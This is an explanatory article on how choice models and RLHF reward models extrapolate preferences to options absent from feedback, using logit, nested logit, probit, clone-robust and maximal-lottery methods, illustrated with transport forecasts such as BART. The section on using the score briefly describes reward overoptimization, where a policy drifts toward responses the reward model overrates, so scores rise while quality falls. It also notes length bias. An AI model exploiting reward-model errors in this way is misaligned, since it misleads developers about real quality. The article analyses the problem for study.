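# How to extend learned preferences to options never seen in feedback

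## What a learned preference is, and the ways an option can be new

A learned preference is a statistical model of what people want, fitted to records of their choices. Transport planners fit such models to surveys of how people travel to work, and AI developers fit them to judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. The model assigns a number to each option (anything a person can choose or judge) and uses these numbers to predict choices that nobody has recorded.

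Those predictions are usually the reason for building a preference model. A city wants to know how many people would ride a new train line before it pays to build it. A developer wants a score for a new chatbot response that no person has read. How much to trust the prediction depends on how the new option differs from the old ones and on what the model could have learned from the old ones.

### Choices, utilities and the logit formula

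The analyst needs a list of choices that records, for each one, the option the person took and the choice set, meaning the options they had at that moment. Daniel McFadden, the economist who developed the standard method in the early 1970s, explained in Access Magazine why he wanted records of individual trips. Planners at the time used total flows between zones of a city, so they could not tell how people would respond to a rerouted bus line or a new rail system. Individual records link each choice to attributes of the options, such as the number of blocks to the bus stop or the minutes spent waiting.

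Preference data for language models look different but have the same structure. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests a curt remark about having been busy. A labeller, the person who judges the responses, prefers the apology, and that preference is one data point.

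People in the same recorded situation do not all make the same choice. Choice models account for this by splitting an option's utility, the number that represents how much a person wants it, into two parts. Train (2003), in the standard textbook chapter *Logit*, writes utility as U = V + ε, where V is the part the researcher can compute from recorded attributes and ε covers everything else. Psychologists who worked on such models before McFadden attributed the randomness to the person. McFadden treated the person's choice as settled and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains. Under McFadden's interpretation, predicting choices about new options calls for caution, because those options may differ from the old ones in exactly the things the analyst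 left out.

If the ε terms are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that a person chooses option i takes a simple form, the logit formula:

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [sum of exp(V(j)) over every option j in the choice set]

Suppose, with invented weights, that each minute of travel takes 0.05 off utility and each dollar takes off 0.4. A 20-minute drive that costs $6 has V = −1.0 − 2.4 = −3.4. A 40-minute bus ride that costs $2 has V = −2.0 − 0.8 = −2.8. The gap is 0.6 in favour of the bus, so

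P(bus) = exp(−2.8) / [exp(−2.8) + exp(−3.4)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.6)] ≈ 0.65

About 65 commuters in 100 take the bus. If traffic slows the bus by ten minutes, the utility gap shrinks to 0.1 and the share drops to about 52 in 100. Adding the same constant to both utilities does not change the shares, since the formula uses only the gap. In practice the analyst does not know the weights and estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

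### A reward model is a logit model with a neural network inside

With two options, the logit formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Statisticians also use it to estimate players' abilities from game results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in modern AI to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who treated it as a special case of a choice rule from the psychologists Luce and Shepard. Train also begins the history of the logit formula with Luce's 1959 work. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) states that the reward model's formula "is a binary logit model".

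A reward model is a model that scores responses or actions after training on human or AI judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers start from a language model, which turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, a long list of numbers. On top they put one small layer that computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The sum is the score r, and it takes the place of V. For each recorded comparison, training lowers the loss

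−log P(chosen beats rejected) = −log( 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))] )

If the chosen response scores 0.6 more than the rejected one, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the loss would be 1.04, and training would adjust the two scores more strongly, in the opposite direction. Minimizing this loss is again maximum likelihood estimation, but over billions of network parameters instead of two weights.

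So the last step of a reward model is linear, as in the bus example. A transport analyst chooses the attributes, such as minutes and dollars, whereas a reward model learns whatever features help it reproduce the verdicts. The developer doesn't have to specify what makes an answer good, but it is hard to tell afterwards which property of a response produced its score.

Comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the scores in each situation. Rawat gives a small example of deciding whether to keep or replace an engine at low and high mileage. One common method recovers rewards that are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, yet they reproduce every preference probability exactly. So if labellers only compare a chatbot's answers to the same prompt, an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

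### Why using the score leads to unfamiliar responses

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In RLHF's third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues show that the ideal solution then gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight on the penalty. A score gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring response by 1.8 when β = 1, and by about 400 when β = 0.1. Developers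 can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the score when the model is used, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) presents as an alternative to training. In best-of-n selection, for example, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Both methods search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrating is most likely where comparisons were scarce, so an extensive search tends to end up there. In RLHF, the search also changes the language model itself. The comparisons usually come from responses the model wrote before this change, and it writes differently afterward. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the options in the training data and those the reward model has to score. Rawat describes the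 penalty as a way to keep the language model out of regions where the reward model is unreliable.

A simulation in the same survey shows how much a free search can lose. In it, a shop learns to set prices from a fixed log of past sales. A learning method with no safeguard against overrated prices earned 25% of the best attainable return, while simply imitating the logged prices earned 97%. Errors in that problem compound from one period to the next, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to a single chatbot response, but the same mechanism applies. If the search is pushed far enough, it ends in overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

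### Four kinds of newness

Some new options are near-duplicates of known ones, such as a second bus on the same road with the same fare and timetable, or a chatbot answer that rewords one people have already judged. The fitted weights give the copy the same utility as the original, −2.8 in the example above, and there is seldom reason to doubt that number. The difficulty is forecasting whose customers the copy will take, which economists call the red bus/blue bus problem.

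An express bus that takes 25 minutes and costs $5 is a new combination of familiar attribute values if the survey contained 25-minute trips and $5 trips but none that were both. The model gives it V = −1.25 − 2.0 = −3.25. Adding the two terms is sound as long as a minute matters as much on an expensive trip as on a cheap one. An analyst with varied records can test this. A language model's equivalent might be an answer that is legally precise and full of jokes, when the feedback contained precise answers and funny answers but none that were both. People who like each quality alone may well dislike the combination.

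Predictions are less well supported outside the observed range. Suppose no fare in the survey exceeded $8 and the new service costs $20. The model still subtracts 0.4 per dollar because the analyst chose a straight line, but there is no data on whether people respond that way at $20. The same problem arises when the longest answer in the feedback was 600 words and a chatbot produces one of 5,000. If labellers tended to prefer the fuller of two short answers, a reward model may keep favouring longer answers far beyond the length any reader would want. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF.

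The hardest case is an attribute that never varied in the feedback or that nobody recorded. One example is a driverless taxi in a city where every vehicle in the survey had a driver. The difference in utility between two options is the sum, over attributes, of each weight times the difference in that attribute. If an attribute's difference is zero in every recorded comparison, its weight drops out of the calculation, so a weight of −5 fits the data exactly as well as a weight of +5, and more records of the same sort would not help. A similar problem arises when a chatbot that has only ever produced text can now delete files, because its past responses never differed in whether a person could undo the result.

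An unrecorded attribute causes errors differently, because its influence ends up in ε. Crowding, for example, affects commuters whether or not the survey asked about it. If crowding on the new line resembles crowding on the old ones, the forecast may still hold, but an unusually empty train will draw riders that the model cannot account for. With text, the missing attribute is often a fact about the outside world, such as whether a cited article exists. If the labellers did not check, their verdicts do not reflect that fact, and the reward model must score the text from its wording alone.

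Real options usually mix these kinds of novelty. When McFadden forecast ridership on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, travellers already knew what a minute or a dollar was worth to them, but the mode of travel was new. How an option is classified also depends on which attributes the analyst has in mind, so the classification is harder to apply to reward models, where nobody has listed the attributes.

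### Two sources of doubt behind one probability

A reward model returns a score for any text, whichever way the text is new, and the score does not indicate how much evidence supports it. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more feedback could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgements themselves, such as disagreement between people, and collecting more feedback does not remove it.

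*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, gives the usual way to divide the variance of a predicted verdict into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two reward models fit the feedback equally well. For one new pair of responses, both put the probability that the first response wins at 0.5. The variance of the verdict is 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric because the models predict the same even split among people. For another pair, one model puts the probability at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The average is again 0.5 and the total variance again 0.25, but 0.16 of that variance is epistemic because it comes from the disagreement between the models. More labels are worth paying for only in the second case.

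The division assumes, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that each response has one true score and that all disagreement between people is noise in their verdicts. Uncertainty about the score is then epistemic by definition. Some researchers instead let the score vary, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. That seems the more accurate description when labellers want different things.

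### Value, substitution and what is good for people

Someone forecasting a new option may want to know how good it is, or how it will change choices among the existing options. A best-of-n program needs only an estimate of how good a new response is, because the response either beats the current best or makes no difference. A transit agency planning a train line needs both forecasts, because two lines with the same ridership can relieve the roads by different amounts, depending on how many of their passengers used to drive rather than take the bus.

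In the logit model, the utilities also determine the second matter. The odds between bus and car stay at 1.8 to 1 whatever option is added, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that this is unlikely to hold when the new option is a close substitute for an existing one. A model can therefore have the new option's value right but get the substitution pattern, meaning which options people give up for the new one, badly wrong.

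Neither forecast shows what would be good for anyone. McFadden observed that people respond more to a parking charge than to the wear on their car, though both cost money. A model that copies this habit will predict traffic well, but it would mislead a planner who read its utilities as a measure of commuters' interests. Lambert makes the general point about reward models by citing Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". Rawat asks whose preferences the score represents when many labellers contribute to it, and describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues. For rewards that are linear in an option's features, the standard Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option above another even when every person ranks them the other way round. In that case the learned preference fails both as a guide to welfare and as a prediction. Failures of prediction are easier to catch, because people eventually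 make the choice and someone can count what they chose.

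## Predicting what a new option takes from the old ones

A new option's customers have to come from somewhere, and the logit formula already implies where. Divide one option's probability by another's, and the sum over the choice set cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(V(i)) / exp(V(j)) = exp(V(i) − V(j))

The right-hand side contains only the two options' own utilities. This is IIA in the form that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave it in 1959. For any two choice sets A and B that both contain i and j,

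P(i | A) / P(j | A) = P(i | B) / P(j | B)

where P(i | A) is the probability that a person picks i when the choice set is A. A new option must therefore take the same fraction of customers from every old one. In the earlier example, 65 commuters in 100 took the bus and 35 drove. If the city adds the express bus with a utility of −3.25, the logit model gives it 29 passengers in 100. It takes 29% of the bus riders, which is 19 people, and 29% of the drivers, which is 10 people. A planner who wants emptier roads would be counting on those 10. But an express bus is much more like an ordinary bus than like a car, and most of its passengers would probably come from the ordinary bus.

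The property is convenient for forecasting. An analyst who has estimated the weights can compute the new option's utility, add one term to the sum and calculate every option's share without further data.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a car and a blue bus have equal utility, so half of commuters use each. The bus company then paints half its buses red and changes nothing else. The logit model now has three options of equal utility, so it predicts that a third of commuters will use each. With buses in nine colours, it would predict that only 10% of commuters drive. We would expect drivers to keep driving and bus riders to split between the two colours, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But that changes the odds of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

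*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. The paper's version adds a second bus maker. Half the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and half prefers company A's red buses to company B's. Under IIA, two-thirds of the population would then choose a red bus from either company over a blue bus, which contradicts the assumption that only half prefer red. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Benson and colleagues that found violations of IIA in many real datasets.

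The mistake comes from ε, the part of utility that the analyst did not record. The logit model assumes that each option has its own independent ε. A commuter who hates waiting in the rain hates it equally for both colours, yet the model draws a separate ε for the red bus, which gives it another chance to beat the car. The assumption does little harm when the options share no important unrecorded features, but a copy shares all of them with the original.

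### Nested logit

Nested logit, which *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) traces to work by McFadden in 1978, lets similar options share part of their ε. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. For each nest the model computes

I = ln [sum of exp(V(j)/λ) over the options j in the nest]

and then treats the whole nest as one option with utility λI. People who choose the nest divide among its members by the logit formula, with V/λ in place of V. When λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit model. The closer λ comes to 0, the more closely the unrecorded parts of the members' utilities agree.

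With both buses in one nest and all utilities at zero, I = ln 2. The nest enters the top-level formula as exp(λ ln 2) = 2^λ, and the car as exp(0) = 1. The car's share is therefore 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is 0.33 at λ = 1, 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and approaches 0.5 as λ goes to 0. IIA still holds between two options in the same nest, but the odds between a car and a bus now depend on which other buses are running.

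The analyst must choose the nests, and for a new option that choice can matter more than anything estimated from data. For example, a door-to-door minibus that costs $5 and takes 25 minutes has the same utility as the express bus, −3.25. It is shared like a bus but stops at the passenger's house like a car. The table gives the forecasts per 100 commuters, with λ = 0.5 wherever the minibus shares a nest.

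| Where the analyst puts the minibus | Passengers | Former bus riders | Former drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In no nest (ordinary logit) | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| With the bus | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| With the car | 26 | 10 | 16 |

The number of drivers who switch varies fourfold, although the utilities are identical in every row. The total number of passengers changes too, since a service that overlaps with a popular one attracts fewer people than expected from its utility alone. The BART forecast involved the same classification problem.

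Past choices may not help to set λ either. If every traveller in the survey chose between one car and one bus, each nest has a single member, λ cancels out of the formula, and every value of λ fits the records equally well. Records of people choosing between an ordinary and an express bus would help. The utility gap between those two is 0.45, so travellers should choose the ordinary bus 61% of the time if λ = 1 and 71% if λ = 0.5. These records only show how closely two known buses substitute for each other, so the analyst still has to assume that the minibus would behave like one of them.

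### Probit and mixed logit

Probit models draw the unrecorded parts of all the utilities from a joint normal distribution, so any two options' utilities can be correlated. In the bus example, suppose the three utilities have equal means and variances, and only the two buses' utilities are correlated, with correlation ρ. The car's share is again a third at ρ = 0. It rises to 0.45 at ρ = 0.9 and to one half at ρ = 1, because anyone who prefers one bus to the car then also prefers the other. A new option adds a correlation with each old option, and the recorded choices provide no evidence about these correlations.

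Mixed logit produces correlation by letting the weights differ from person to person. Suppose half the commuters add 3 to the utility of any bus, whatever its colour, and the other half subtract 3. With one bus, 5% of the bus lovers drive and 95% of the bus haters do, so the car's overall share is 50%. When the red bus arrives, IIA still holds for each person, but few bus lovers were driving to begin with, and few bus haters switch to the new bus. The car's overall share therefore falls only to 47%, whereas ordinary logit would predict 33%.

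*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* credits this approach to Berry in 1995 and to Train's textbook. It handles new options better than nests do, because the correlations between options follow from their attributes. People's feelings about travelling with strangers affect the minibus as they do the bus, and their feelings about walking to a stop affect it as they do the car. Someone must still decide which attributes to record and which weights may vary between people, although some researchers take the attributes from texts or pictures of the options by fitting mixed logit to embeddings.

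### How near-duplicates split the vote in reward learning

Reward models use the logit formula, so they also assume IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the bus problem with three words. A language model guesses a person's favourite pet by answering "dog", "cat" or "feline". If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, the three answers deserve equal scores. The logit model then predicts that half the people choose "dog" when the alternative is "cat", but only a third do when "feline" is added. Since "feline" is a synonym for "cat", adding it should leave the share choosing "dog" at half.

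In transport, this error spoils a forecast. In reward learning it does damage earlier, when developers fit scores to recorded choices, and there it can put the scores in the wrong order. In Xu and colleagues' derivation, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another. Labellers see three responses, of which y1 and y2 are near-identical examples of the majority's kind and y3 is the minority's kind. The majority splits its vote at random, so y1 and y2 each win 30% of the choices and y3 wins 40%. The only scores that reproduce these shares satisfy

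r(y3) − r(y1) = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

and the response that most people like less gets the higher score. If labellers see only y1 and y3, the majority's response wins 60 to 40, and the gap is ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41, in the right direction. Training can turn a small reversal into a large one. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the minority's response by about 18.

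Xu and colleagues also prove when this happens in a simplified population with two kinds of people and two kinds of message. The condition applies to queries, the sets of responses shown to labellers, that contain both kinds of message. If the majority's preferred kind makes up a larger share of the responses in these queries than the majority does of the population, then with enough data the trained language model produces almost only the minority's kind. This can't happen when each query is a pair, because each kind then makes up half the responses. But suppose each query contains four responses from a language model that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time. That kind then makes up 66% of the responses in queries containing both, so a majority of 60% would see the model produce almost only the minority's kind. The risk grows as the original language model gets better at writing what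 most people want.

Xu and colleagues then tested the effect on text, using two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked both whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also stood in for the labellers. They told it to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in 70%, and it picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, regardless of how many there were to choose from. They trained one reward model on 800 queries with one response from each model, and another on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 test pairs, the first reward model chose the preferred response about 70% of the time. The second did so less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

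The result follows from simple division. Three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the only GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. Xu and colleagues used simulated labellers and reported one question, though they write that other prompts led to similar results. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well but doesn't measure how often real feedback contains three answers of one kind and one of another.

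### How far paired comparisons avoid the problem

Xu and colleagues note that the flaw is not pronounced in standard RLHF with paired comparisons. A pair contains no third response that could split the vote. But developers also collect choices from longer lists, and *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) fits the logit formula, with independent noise for each response, to such choices. If a list includes several versions of one answer, labellers could split their votes among them.

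Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairs, but warn that this may also have flaws. Whether it helps depends on what the labellers report. If they name only a favourite, y3 beats y1 in 40% of the queries and y1 beats y3 in 30%, so the fitted gap is still ln(4/3). If they rank all three responses, the majority puts both y1 and y2 above y3, so y1 beats y3 by 60 to 40 and the scores are in the right order.

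Some training methods go wrong even with paired comparisons. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it uses the log-probability of each message as its score. Suppose there are two kinds of message, and 60% of people prefer the first, which has 10 possible wordings. Training on paired comparisons makes each wording of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If the second kind also has 10 wordings, the first gets 60% of the output, as intended. If the second kind has 100 wordings, the first gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

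Paired comparisons also lack information that a better model would need. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied a probit reward model with correlated utilities and proved that paired comparisons cannot determine the correlations, however many a developer collects. In the bus example, if the car, the blue bus and the red bus are equally popular, every pair splits evenly whether or not the buses are copies of each other. When people choose among all three, each option gets a third of the choices if the buses are unrelated, but the car gets 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4 if the buses are copies. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that choices of the best of three are enough to recover all the average utilities and correlations in the probit model.

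Best-of-three queries thus provide the information needed to fit a correlated reward model, although they mislead a logit one. Modeling correlations would help with more than duplicates. It lets a user's fondness for one response raise the predicted appeal of similar ones, whereas under the logit model, a user's past choices do not change the predicted appeal of a response the user has not seen. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. However, their method estimates correlations only among a fixed list of responses, and the number of triples it needs grows roughly with the square of the list's length. A response outside the list has no estimated correlations, just as a new train line has none in a probit model of travel.

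### Duplicates can change scores even when labellers see only pairs

Xu and colleagues' reassuring result about pairs holds for their two-group population. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that duplicates can still distort the standard method when people disagree in more complicated ways. They start from the fact that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate if every pair is compared equally often and each response has its own free score. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, gives the same order. A response's rank therefore depends on which other responses it was compared with and how many versions of each there were.

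Their example has three groups, which make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and rank three responses in different orders. The table shows how often each response wins, with 0.50 for a response against itself or an exact copy, and the totals before and after adding a copy of c.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total with one c | Total with two c's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
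| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With one c, response a has the highest score. Adding a copy of c moves b to the top, because b does well against c and is now compared with it twice, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. The effect depends on disagreement that no single set of scores can express. If one score per response reproduced every win rate, comparisons with the copy would fit the same scores.

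Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models more often produce paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. If a new response is close enough to an old one, the two should receive nearly the same score, and every other score should barely change. They prove that the standard method lacks this property and propose a weighted version that has it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In a square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very near the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the others only to 0.34 and 0.24.

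In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored descriptions about art highest. The weighted method's averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that the study does not show how common such clusters are, and that ordinary answers to this prompt may be more balanced. Their proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but in real feedback a response often appears in only one.

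The weights depend on how the developer measures distance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the guarantee holds only for the embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses that the developer has chosen. Two medical answers that differ in one digit of a dose may lie very close together in an embedding, but a patient would not consider them duplicates. Choosing the distance measure is the same kind of decision as choosing a nest for the minibus, except that the developer makes it once for all responses instead of for each new one.

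### Two conditions called IIA

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) write in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that standard RLHF violates IIA, while Xu and colleagues write that it assumes IIA. Both are correct because they use the name for different conditions, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain in an appendix. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition, which requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to stay the same when the choice set changes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean a condition from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

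In their example, five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but across all the paired comparisons red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, because everyone prefers red to green. A Bradley–Terry model fitted with equal weight on all three pairs therefore scores red highest and predicts that about 58% of people would choose red over blue, when in fact 40% would.

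This model satisfies Luce's condition because it predicts 58% for red over blue in any choice set, but it violates Arrow's because it would have predicted 40% without green in the training data. If real people violate Luce's condition, forecasts of the shares after a new option is added may be wrong. Feedback on a new option can reverse the order of two old ones if the fitting method violates Arrow's condition.

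Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory that assigns each response a probability. No other lottery would beat the maximal lottery on average in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. The researchers compared the two methods by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons based on the five people. The models trained with standard RLHF nearly always answered blue when the options were red and blue, but nearly always red when green was added. Those trained with the maximal-lottery method answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour lost to another by a majority, the maximal-lottery models named each colour about a third of the time, whereas the RLHF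 models settled on one.

The simulation removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which normally softens such extremes, and it allowed only three answers. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response leaves a maximal lottery unchanged, but adding an approximate copy, such as a paraphrase, can change it, however close the resemblance. The method also requires the rate at which each response beats every other. The simulation's program looked up these rates in the synthetic data and treated any colour missing from the data as losing to every colour present. Under that rule, a response that nobody has judged loses to every familiar one, so a developer who wants to treat new responses fairly must first predict how they would compare.

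## Valuing a new option by its attributes

To forecast whose customers a new option will take, we first need to assign it a utility, usually by describing new and old options by the same attributes. The economist Kelvin Lancaster gave the reasoning in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), arguing that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. A meal, for example, provides nutrition and pleasure, and other meals provide them in different proportions. If people want characteristics, most new goods are new mixtures of things they already want. The theory economists used at the time treated every good as a separate object of preference, so nothing they knew about preferences for old goods carried over to a new one. One complication, which Lancaster noted, is that goods can have characteristics together that they lack separately, as food and company can at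 a dinner party.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List put the idea more generally in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016). They suppose that only some of an option's properties motivate a person, and that the person ranks combinations of those properties. Two options with the same motivating properties are then equally good to that person, even if they differ in other ways. Because a new option can combine familiar properties, the ranking can also predict choices among options the person has never encountered. The prediction fails if the new option has a motivating property that the ranking doesn't cover, or if the new setting changes which properties matter to the person. Dietrich and List's framework allows for the second possibility. For example, an epidemic may lead a commuter to consider the risk of infection on a train for the first time.

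Attribute-based extrapolation assumes that each attribute contributes a fixed amount to an option's value, whatever the other attributes are. The argument so far doesn't require this assumption, but it greatly simplifies the problem. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, which a person could rank in any order. If contributions are fixed, ten weights determine the whole ranking, and an analyst can estimate them from a few hundred recorded choices.

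### Estimate the weights, describe the option, add up

In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) fitted a logit model to how 771 people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to work before BART opened. The table applies four of the model's weights to two made-up services. All times and fares are for the round trip, and the traveller earns 10 cents a minute after tax.

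| Attribute | Weight | Existing bus | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding | −0.0259 per minute | 60 min: −1.554 | 40 min: −1.036 |
| Walking | −0.0689 per minute | 10 min: −0.689 | 20 min: −1.378 |
| Interval between vehicles | −0.0318 per minute | 40 min: −1.272 | 20 min: −0.636 |
| Fare | −0.0284 per minute of wages | $1: −0.284 | $2: −0.568 |
| Total | | −3.799 | −3.618 |

The new line scores 0.18 higher than the bus, so the model predicts that 1.2 travellers will choose it for each one who chooses the bus. The analyst needs only the new line's timetable, fares and station locations, not data from its riders.

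The method requires each attribute's weight to mean the same thing for every option. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Application to Short-Term Travel Decisions* calls attributes that all the options share "generic". Even travel time may not qualify. In Train's data, a minute in a car lowered utility by 0.0644, two and a half times as much as a minute on a bus, probably because driving in rush-hour traffic is hard work. Someone forecasting demand for a driverless taxi would have to decide whether to use the car weight or the bus weight. For a 40-minute ride, that choice changes the utility by 1.5, more than any of the differences in the table.

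### A new option has no constant

Most choice models also give each option a constant of its own:

V(i) = a(i) + w₁x₁(i) + w₂x₂(i) + ...

Here the x's are the option's attributes, the w's are the common weights, and a(i) is the constant, which represents the average effect of everything the analyst did not record, such as comfort or fear of crime on public transport. Constants improve the fit to old choices because each one is set so that the model reproduces that option's share of the choices in the survey. A model with only constants would reproduce every share exactly but could not make a prediction for a new option.

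A new option has no observed share to reproduce, so the records can't determine its constant. The analyst can set it to zero, copy it from an option that seems similar, or fit it to surveys of what people say they would choose. This choice is a matter of judgement, and it directly affects the forecast. If the new line in the table had a constant of −1, the odds would fall from 1.2 to 0.44 travellers for each one on the bus, the same effect as another 15 minutes of walking.

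### What the BART forecast got right

BART gave researchers a rare chance to check such a forecast. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls looking for an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for an entirely new way to travel. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast, which McFadden describes as a loose calculation from traffic flows "with a dollop of BART boosterism", was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. By his account, his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

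The other shares in McFadden's account were further off. The model predicted that 55.8% of workers would drive alone, but 59.9% did. It predicted 14.9% on buses against an actual 12.2%, and 22.9% in carpools against 21.7%. Since shares must add up to 100%, underestimating solo driving meant overestimating other modes, mostly buses.

Train's validation paper shows that the BART figure needs a qualification. Train split BART into three options, by whether people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car, and reported two comparisons. The first covers every option, and the second leaves out the option of walking to BART and the four people in the sample who chose it.

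| Way to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden's eight figures come from the second comparison. With every option included, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, which was almost twice the actual share and closer to the official forecast of 15%. All of the excess came from the prediction that 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, when 0.6% did.

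Leaving out that option is a fair way to test the rest of the model. Under IIA, removing an option does not change the odds among the others, so the remaining predictions are still well defined. They were accurate for BART: 5.3% against 5.2% for people who drove to the station, and 1.1% against 1.0% for those who took a bus. But a planner in 1973 would have had no reason to leave out the walkers, because the error in predicting their share could be seen only after the 1975 interviews. The sample was also small. The four walkers were 0.63% of it, so it had about 635 workers, of whom about 39 used BART in one of the other two ways. Sampling error alone could change their share by about two percentage points, so agreement within 0.2 of a point is partly luck.

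McFadden writes that the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. In the full comparison, the model predicted too few people driving to BART stations, 3.9% against an actual 5.2%, and far too many walking. These errors offset each other, but much too little to make the predicted total accurate.

### Why the model expected so many walkers

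The logit model predicted 37% too many public transport users, and Train considered three explanations. One was IIA, which could have inflated the total for public transport by treating five bus and BART options as unrelated. To test this, Train fitted two models in which people first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then choose a particular service. The first described public transport by its most likely service and still overpredicted by 35%. The second, which is close to nested logit, combined all the services and overpredicted by 22%. Train concluded that IIA was not a primary cause, but the second model removed about two-fifths of the excess, which seems too much to dismiss. The longer working paper that Train was summarizing covers further versions and the difficulty of getting "reasonable" forecasts from them.

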